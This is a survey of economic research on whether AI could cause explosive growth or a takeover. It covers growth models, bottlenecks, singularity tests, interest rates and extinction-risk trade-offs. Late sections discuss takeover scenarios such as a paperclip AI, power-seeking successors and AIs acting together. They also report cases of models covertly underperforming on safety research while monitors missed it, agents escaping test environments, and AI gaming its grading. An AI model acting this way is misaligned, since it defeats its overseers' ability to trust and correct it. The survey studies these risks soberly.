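Tom Davidson's 2021 work on explosive growth focuses on ideas. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), for most of history more ideas led to more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened once families stopped having more children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI systems, which can produce more ideas. Davidson estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time to bring 30% growth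 by 2100.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be confident of it either. Land, energy and other inputs that are slow to expand could hold it back. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth by 2100 about even odds if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives.

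Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one unless production is also automated.

### When ideas make growth accelerate

A standard equation for the production of ideas is

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

The number of new ideas produced in each period is q × R^λ × Q^φ, where Q is the stock of existing ideas, R is research resources, and q is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is negative if past discoveries make the next ones harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on earlier research into how much harder ideas have become to find. With these values, the growth rate of ideas, which is new ideas divided by Q, is q × R / Q³.

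Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research therefore needs eight times the resources to keep ideas growing at the same rate. That is a severe limit when research depends on people. If AI does the research, new ideas raise output, and the extra output can pay for more AI researchers. The outcome then depends on how much a doubling of ideas raises research resources:

- If resources rise fourfold, the growth rate halves with each doubling, and progress fizzles out.
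- If they rise eightfold, growth stays constant.
- If they rise sixteenfold, the growth rate doubles with each doubling, and growth explodes.

If R rises in proportion to Q^k, growth accelerates without limit when λk is greater than 1 − φ. With Jones and Tonetti's values, k has to be above 3.

In the model, output then becomes infinite on a definite date, which some economists call a singularity. Real output cannot become infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

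Meeting the condition also doesn't mean that an explosion is close. A quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year becomes infinite after 50 years if its growth rate doubles every time the quantity doubles, but after 500 years if its growth rate rises by only 7% with each doubling. So an economist can accept that AI will eventually cause explosive growth and still give it almost no chance of happening this century.

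### How scarce tasks limit output

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation in an economy where output requires many different tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the shrinking set of tasks that only people can do limits total output. According to Jones and Tonetti, the model still allows explosive growth if AI does all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

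The limit is easiest to calculate at an elasticity of 0.5. Divide all tasks into a group X, which AI will make free, and a group Z, which it will leave unchanged. The formula for output is then

1 / output = a/X + b/Z

where X and Z also stand for the amount of each kind of work, and a and b for its importance. If the X tasks account for a share s of all spending, a/X makes up the same share of the right-hand side. Making those tasks free removes that term and leaves 1 − s of the original total, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Travel works the same way. If half of a journey's time is a flight and the plane becomes infinitely fast, the journey still takes half as long as before.

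Jones and Tonetti show that for any elasticity σ below 1, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The last column of the table shows the gain at an elasticity of 0.5, spread over ten years.

| Share of spending on tasks AI makes free | Output multiple, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Extra growth per year for ten years, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.2% |
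| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.1% |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 7.2% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 58% |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. The one-third row uses Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for the share of GDP that comes from all mental work. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in all of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

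These results don't rule out explosive growth. For output to grow 30% a year for a decade, AI would have to make 93% of the economy free in that time at an elasticity of 0.5, and 99.8% at 0.3. If 5% of tasks stayed human forever, output could rise twentyfold at an elasticity of 0.5, but only once. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If no essential task stayed human, nothing in the formula would limit output.

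The formula probably understates the gain, because it holds the amount of work in the remaining tasks fixed. In effect, it assumes that people who lose their jobs to AI do nothing afterwards. If AI made half of all tasks free and the workers and machines from those tasks were just as productive in the other half, output would quadruple instead of doubling. The size of this extra gain depends on whether, for example, displaced programmers can become good nurses or electricians.

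The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario imply that output in 2050 would be 25% higher than in their ordinary forecast. Under the formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise that much if a fifth of the economy became free. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would take two-fifths. Both shares are low for machines that surpass people at most tasks, unless firms are very slow to use them.

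### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They find that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But this improvement adds little to growth if machines always do the same tasks, because those tasks become cheap and the others hold output back. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth would have been 87% lower. Most of the gain came from continually shifting tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

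They then simulate two futures, one in which AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector and one in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
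| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite income by about 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

The difference comes from the idea equation. In the first simulation, k is about 2.9, just below the threshold of 3, so growth would converge extremely slowly to 19% a year. In the second, k is about 6.2, so growth explodes.

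In the first simulation, the results for 75 years are almost the same whether or not humans always do some tasks. An economist who expects AI to resemble past automation therefore doesn't need to decide whether machines will eventually do everything. In the faster simulation, the outcome depends on this within about 35 years.

The historical estimate rests partly on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". There are no statistics on what share of tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people in the private business sector would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding would largely disappear.

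Critics mostly object to the choice of scenarios. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider. It also cites 13% growth by 2040 in their fastest case, compared with nearly 10% in their March draft. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

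Charles Jones defends the cautious view with the history of computing. In comments quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that more computing power alone doesn't cause explosive growth, but weaker evidence about AI that can decide what to compute, because people made those decisions throughout the period.

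Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may bring AI's dangers sooner even as they delay its benefits. Raising output substantially requires improving nearly every link in a chain, but someone can do damage by breaking only one, perhaps by using AI to hack the financial system. Economists who dismiss explosive growth because of bottlenecks therefore can't dismiss catastrophic misuse for the same reason.

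### When automated AI research causes an explosion

AI could speed up growth much sooner if it first sped up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. Earlier technologies also had such loops. For instance, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips.

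Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the loop in which AI speeds up AI research with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model as long as automation spreads fast enough.

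Jones and Tonetti get a much slower result partly because they extrapolate from decades of data on American industry, while Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent trends in AI. The six-year figure is also based on the assumption that AI has already taken over all software research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the loop inside AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if AI companies stopped adding staff and computing power. Three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

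1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability, has roughly tripled each year. So have research inputs. That gives a return of about 1.
2. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. In the units of the calculation, this number is 6.5.
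3. **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much each extra point on the index raises research effort, and it is the hardest to measure.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would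 be 2% to 4% a point.

This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the engineers' 9%. Productivity gains may also have accelerated recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the latest gain would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

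### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit progress. For example, a cancer drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it.

Computing power for experiments may be the bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million automated researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for the same chips. But a study of how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive, so nobody knows how much limited computing power would slow progress.

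Each doubling of the number of researchers may also speed up progress less than the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, every doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion. In practice, researchers need separate useful tasks whose results they can combine. Epoch AI still thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion, but a later one.

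*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that more copies of an AI system are no substitute for a better one. Some models imply otherwise, for example that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does per unit of computing power.

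Progress could also stall partway. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, efficiency would only double, just as output only doubles when half of all tasks become free. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth like this, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

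An explosion in AI's abilities might still leave GDP growth modest. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is most likely to accelerate in work where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. If AI became superhuman there but remained mediocre elsewhere, most of the economy would still be a bottleneck on growth.

### How the premises look in 2026

The premise that AI can produce ideas has the most support. Carollo and colleagues cite the solution of a Millennium Prize problem as a sign that AI is speeding up research. AI is also getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often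 fail at complex debugging.

Other figures measure activity more than discovery. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth suggests the company finds the work valuable, though the share may have started close to zero.

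There is less evidence that AI can replace people across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. These answers mostly reflect slow adoption and are a poor guide to what AI could eventually do. Much of the remaining work would also need capable robots.

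The premise that output buys more AI is already partly true. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But much of the money has come from investors expecting future returns rather than from AI revenue, so the loop from output to more AI doesn't yet sustain itself. Local political opposition also limits it, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

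Many of the numbers in these models come from technologies that worked very differently from AI, or from the researchers' own judgement.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US TFP growth since 1950 | 1.2% a year | Official statistics |
| Share of tasks automated | 33% in 1950, 81% in 2023 | ChatGPT's estimates |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 | Studies of how firms replace workers with capital |
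| How much harder ideas become to find | φ = −2 | Past research, done mainly by people |
| How fast people improve at their tasks | 0.5% a year | Jones and Tonetti's own judgement |
| Share of tasks that stay human forever | 3% or none | Chosen to illustrate different outcomes |
| Research gain per point of AI ability | 9% | Engineers' estimates of their own productivity |

The size of the bottleneck depends most on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 for substitution between capital and labour, and argue that the figure for tasks should be at or below these. At 0.3, making half the economy free raises output by 35%, while at 0.7 it raises output fivefold. They support the low figure with the share of American income that goes to owners of computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously. Such a fall is expected if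 the elasticity is below 1, but throughout this period people still had to do the tasks that computers couldn't.

Any estimate of the share of tasks that will stay human is speculation. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably still do some work for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or comforting a patient with dementia. Some of this work may be hard to automate, and some may stay human only because customers want a person to do it. Either kind limits growth only if the economy can't do without it.

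### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching explosion in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considered the key question to be how easily information technology can replace other inputs. He proposed six tests, which he published in a revised version in 2021:

- Capital can readily replace labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1.
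- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- The value of capital is rising relative to output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- Information technology makes up a growing share of capital.
- A growing part of productivity growth is missing from the official accounts.

He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, interprets this as not before 2100 and notes that productivity growth was slowing, when an approaching singularity should have made it accelerate.

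The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests every month. It keeps three, on productivity, capital's share of income and information technology, and adds others such as interest rates and energy use. For each of its 12 indicators, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate what the figures would look like if nothing had changed. A reading above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence.

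| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how far machines make goods without people |
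| Contradictory evidence | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". If nothing had changed and the indicators moved independently, on average about two of the 12 would give mild evidence of a transformation, fewer than one would give strong evidence and two or three would contradict it. The results therefore lean towards a transformation, but AI isn't necessarily the cause. Both strong readings continue trends that began long before ChatGPT, and the lab deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence. Furman found that the data-centre boom had pushed up interest rates, so the boom itself may be why they are high.

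The neutral readings matter more for explosive growth. One is the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. This share would approach 100% if machines could make more machines without people, but it is flat or falling slightly.

The tracker leaves out the test Nordhaus cared about most, which measures how easily capital can replace labour, because up-to-date estimates are hard to produce. The tracker can still help to choose between Jones and Tonetti's simulations. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year and exceeds 6% by 2030, while actual output growth in mid-2026 was still close to its historical average.

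## Economists' arguments against an AI takeover

Bottlenecks that slow economic growth wouldn't stop AI systems from seizing power, so economists who doubt a takeover need other arguments. The best-documented ones come from individual economists. None of the Clark Center's AI polls asked about takeover, and Karger and colleagues report no forecasts of it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, describe economists as less pessimistic than AI researchers about extinction, citing a survey by Anton Korinek and colleagues. But the paper's only figures from that survey are for when human-level AI will arrive. The median economist expected it after 2070, and the median AI researcher before 2050. An economist who expects human-level AI that late could think a takeover unlikely for decades without having any view on whether people could control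 the technology.

### Gans's paperclip model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it became far more capable than people, it might turn everything on Earth into paperclips. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) accepts this premise and asks how the AI would gain the power to do it.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses a model of a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents take whatever weaker ones own. An AI that is stronger than every person and can make paperclips out of anything ends up with everything. But the AI starts with no power, and Gans makes two assumptions about how it could get some:

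- An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI has the same problem as its makers. A power-seeking AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never creates one. It can still create AIs that do research, because they can't overpower it. It gets its materials through trade.

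Gans discusses two ways the argument could fail. First, an AI might be better than people at building a successor that shares its goals. He doubts this, because a successor could never be certain that it had finished its job and would keep gathering resources. Second, an AI might become more powerful without creating a separate AI or losing its original goal. The catastrophe would then again be possible, and Gans says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this.

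The result also depends on betrayal being certain. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 1,000 paperclips with what it has, or a trillion with the help of a loyal power-seeking AI. If the chance of loyalty is one in a million, creating the second AI yields a million paperclips on average, so an AI trying to make as many as possible would create it.

Gans shows that a takeover doesn't necessarily follow from great intelligence and a bad goal. But this is weak evidence that a takeover is unlikely, since nobody knows whether his first assumption is true of real AI. His model also doesn't rule out people building a power-seeking AI themselves. A column summarising the argument, quoted in *AI and the paperclip problem*, suggests that such people may be the greater threat.

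### Hanson on competition and law

Robin Hanson of George Mason University expects competition and law to restrain AI, much as they restrain companies. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that innovation nearly always comes in small steps spread over many organisations, so the best AIs will have rivals that are almost as good. He also argues that companies whose AI misbehaves will lose customers and face lawsuits, which gives them a reason to test it thoroughly. Hanson expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which rarely threaten the rest of the world.

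He doesn't think AI needs human morals for this to work. In his view, people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval. A group that seized everyone else's property would also have to worry that another group would later do the same to it.

In *AI Risk Again*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson measures the problem of control by what leaders extract from their organisations at the expense of owners and customers. He thinks people could tolerate AI taking two or four times as much. If managers take 5% of a firm's output today, for example, AI managers might take 20%. The owners would keep 80% instead of 95%, but would still be far better off if output had doubled.

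Hanson argues that one AI could take over the world only if it grew from a tiny part of the economy to become more powerful than everyone else combined. It would also have to keep its key innovation from rivals, coordinate its own enormous operations, and have goals that its makers failed to notice in testing. He considers this possible but very unlike anything in past experience.

Unlike the typical sceptic, Hanson takes explosive growth seriously. He expects that within the next few centuries the economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade and then double every few months or faster. He also predicts that artificial life will eventually rule the Earth, according to Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He is therefore much more confident that people will avoid a sudden, violent takeover than that they will stay in charge forever.

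The main objection is that laws restrain only those who can't overthrow the courts. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* argues that customers can't switch to a competitor after an AI product has dismantled the military. Hanson would reply that no single AI will be strong enough to do this. But that depends on how evenly AI progress is spread, and economists haven't settled whether automated AI research could give one company a decisive lead.

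Several AIs could also act together. Fear of a second revolution might stop AIs from attacking each other, but they would have less reason to spare people, who would be the weakest group. Hanson's argument is good against a single AI suddenly overpowering the world, but weaker against a gradual loss of control to many AIs at once.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, also at George Mason University, objects to the quality of the evidence. On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, he challenged people who fear extinction to produce a mathematical model of it, according to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model*. One respondent in that discussion imagined someone asking, ten million years ago, for a model of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. No trend in the data would have shown the threat, and anyone who suggested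 that the chimpanzees' descendants might invent weapons would have seemed to be making up stories.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a race to build AGI in which all the competitors share the risk of disaster, and Charles Jones has modelled extinction. But such models mostly show how people should act if there is a risk, and they take its probability as an input. Cowen is therefore right that nobody has derived the chance of extinction from tested theory, which is a reason to distrust precise estimates, including very low ones.

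Cowen has also argued that nobody can predict the effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. Scott Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that having no idea when something will happen is not a reason to think it won't happen soon.

Cowen also argues that investors don't seem worried. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called real interest rates and stock prices "startlingly normal". More recently he has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that these people's investment advice is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful and then possibly kill everyone, and investors can profit only from the first part of that forecast.

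### Why both extinction and explosive growth should raise interest rates

Real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be a better guide than share prices to whether people expect extreme outcomes. The prospect of extinction should lower share prices, while the prospect of rapid growth might raise them, so the two effects could cancel out. Chow and colleagues argue that both prospects should raise real interest rates, because both give people less reason to save.

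Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend $1,000 for a year. She is slightly impatient, so she would want 1% interest even if she expected nothing to change. An extra dollar is also worth less to her the richer she is, and half as much if her income doubles. If she expects to be 30% richer next year, $1,000 then is worth only as much to her as $769 now. If she sees a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then, she has only a 90% chance of ever spending the money. The lowest rate she will accept is given by

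1 + rate = 1.01 × (1 + income growth) / (1 − chance of extinction)

| What she expects over the next year | Lowest real rate she will accept |
|---|---|
| Income rises 2% | 3% |
| Income rises 30% | 31% |
| Income rises 2%, with a 10% chance of extinction | 14% |
| Income rises 2%, with a 1% chance of extinction | 4% |

If many people thought this way, fewer would lend and more would want to borrow, and interest rates would rise throughout the economy.

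Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a forum post in January 2023, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

In their later paper, they tested whether expected growth raises interest rates. Inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, give a direct measure of real rates. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using surveys of inflation expectations in 89 countries. These results are reasonable evidence for ordinary changes in growth, but applying them to growth of 30% a year is a large extrapolation, because none of the four countries with bond data has come close to growing that fast.

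### How large a risk would show up

Interest rates can't reveal whether investors are hopeful or fearful about advanced AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that "doom" and "bliss" (growth so fast that scarcity disappears) have the same effect on bond prices. In either case a bond is worthless to its owner, who is dead or already has everything money can buy.

The same logic shows roughly how large a risk would have to be to show up in interest rates. The table shows how far the real rate would rise above an assumed ordinary level of 3% if investors saw a chance of doom or bliss before the bond matured.

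| Combined chance of doom or bliss | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 7 points | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 27 points | 8 points |

Interest rates near 3% are strong evidence that investors don't expect extinction or explosive growth within a decade, but they are almost no evidence about smaller risks. A 5% chance of extinction within 30 years would add only 0.2 percentage points to the 30-year rate. The ordinary 30-year Treasury yield fell by nearly that much in six trading days in November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

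### Objections to the test

The most serious objection is that average growth may not matter much to the people who buy bonds. If the woman in the example expects AI to cut her income by a third, she will want to save as much as possible, and the formula gives a rate of −33%. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Fear of losing work to AI could therefore keep interest rates low even if bond buyers expect explosive growth.

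Different assumptions about ownership can produce the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households that expect their share of AI's future labour to depend on their wealth when it arrives. In this model, interest rates rise substantially before AI has transformed anything.

New products could also give people a reason to save. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth makes new and better things available as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expected to buy an extra twenty years of healthy life in 2045 might save more now, even if she expected to be much richer by then.

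The test also concerns extinction rather than takeover. People who expected a takeover to leave them alive but poorer, with their bonds still paying, would have a reason to save more, and that saving would lower interest rates.

### Interest rates in 2026

Real interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues proposed the test. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considered this within the normal historical range and far below what investors would demand if they expected 30% growth. But he said that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates, and that a much larger acceleration was possible in the long run.

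At an auction in August, investors bought 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the year's rise mostly to inflation from the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by governments and companies. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Both rates are close to the 3% that the woman in the example would want if she expected ordinary growth and no catastrophe.

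In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examined whether AI news could explain the rise in the neutral real interest rate, which many estimates put at about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around major AI releases, the rate fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the estimate. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

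Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), which revises and extends their 2025 paper, reports a similar pattern around 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

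In the simplest model, this means that investors responded to faster AI progress by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of doom or bliss, which would be odd. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, including that the gains from AI might go to wealthy households that save much of their income, or that those gains might make US government debt safer. They can't tell which explanation is right. Investors do seem to react to AI progress, but economists don't know what the reaction means, so it is risky to use bond prices as evidence that AI is safe.

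### Acemoglu and the argument about distraction

Another common argument, often associated with Daron Acemoglu, is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. His work fits this view, since it concentrates on automation, manipulation and who controls the technology. In July 2026 he discussed the centralisation of AI and the meaning of "pro-worker AI" with Cowen in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler.

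This argument is about what deserves attention and gives no reason to think extinction is less likely. It also assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about the other, when some policies would help with both. Acemoglu has studied one such policy, gradual adoption. He and Todd Lensman modelled a powerful new technology that might cause a disaster, though not extinction, and found that society should adopt it gradually if adoption is hard to reverse.

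### The assumption that AI does what its owner wants

Most growth and wage models treat AI as capital, whose output belongs to its owner, and have no term for a machine that works against its owner. Wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, and output can become infinite in Jones and Tonetti's, but neither model can produce a takeover, however capable the machines become. So the absence of takeovers from these models is not evidence that one is unlikely. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) places the models that do include such risks in a separate strand of research.

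Economists study disobedience as a principal-agent problem, in which an owner hires someone with different interests and tries to design pay and supervision that will keep them honest. Hanson's argument applies this idea. But Gans warns that such tools are imperfect even with people and can't eliminate large-scale risks from a very powerful agent.

In 2026, AI companies reported cases of their systems acting against instructions. OpenAI wrote in November that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. Reuters reported in December that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These cases are good evidence against treating AI as obedient capital. They also count somewhat against Hanson's expectation that companies will catch misbehaviour through testing,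 although the companies did eventually find and report it. They are weaker evidence that a takeover is likely, because escaping a test environment is far easier than taking control of a country.

Some AI researchers think the danger is close. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that AI is learning to game the grading. Economists know a similar problem from schools that pay teachers based on test results.

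Investors apparently don't expect extinction within three years, since even a 10% chance of it would add almost four percentage points to the three-year real interest rate. But this doesn't contradict Christiano, who was talking about an AI takeover, which people might survive.

### Economists who take the risk seriously

Economists have written little about how to make AI pursue human goals. In 2023, Chow and colleagues named only three exceptions: Gans's paper, one by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, and one by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who compare the problem to writing a contract that can't cover every situation.

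Several economists have treated extinction as a risk worth analysing. Philip Trammell has modelled how the danger from new technology might change as a society gets richer. Korinek, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal included safety in their research agenda, and Silvana Tenreyro cited existential risk when she voted in favour of slowing AI. Charles Jones has calculated how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth.

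## Charles Jones's calculations of growth against extinction risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has calculated what chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return for a much richer world. His answer in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) ranges from almost none to a third or more, depending mainly on how much people who are already rich would gain from getting richer and on whether AI would also help them live longer.

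### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simplest version of the model, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

To compare the gain with the danger, he needs a value for a year of life. Typical American estimates put it at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. A 1% risk of losing it costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. The general rule is to keep running the AI as long as

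yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer. With a 1% risk, society should stop when it reaches ten. With a 2% risk, the cost is already 12% at the start, so society should never switch the AI on.

### Why curvature matters so much

How soon the multiple reaches ten depends on the utility function, a formula for how good life is at each level of consumption. Its curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much at a curvature of 1, a quarter as much at 2 and an eighth as much at 3. Jones uses a standard form:

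utility = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

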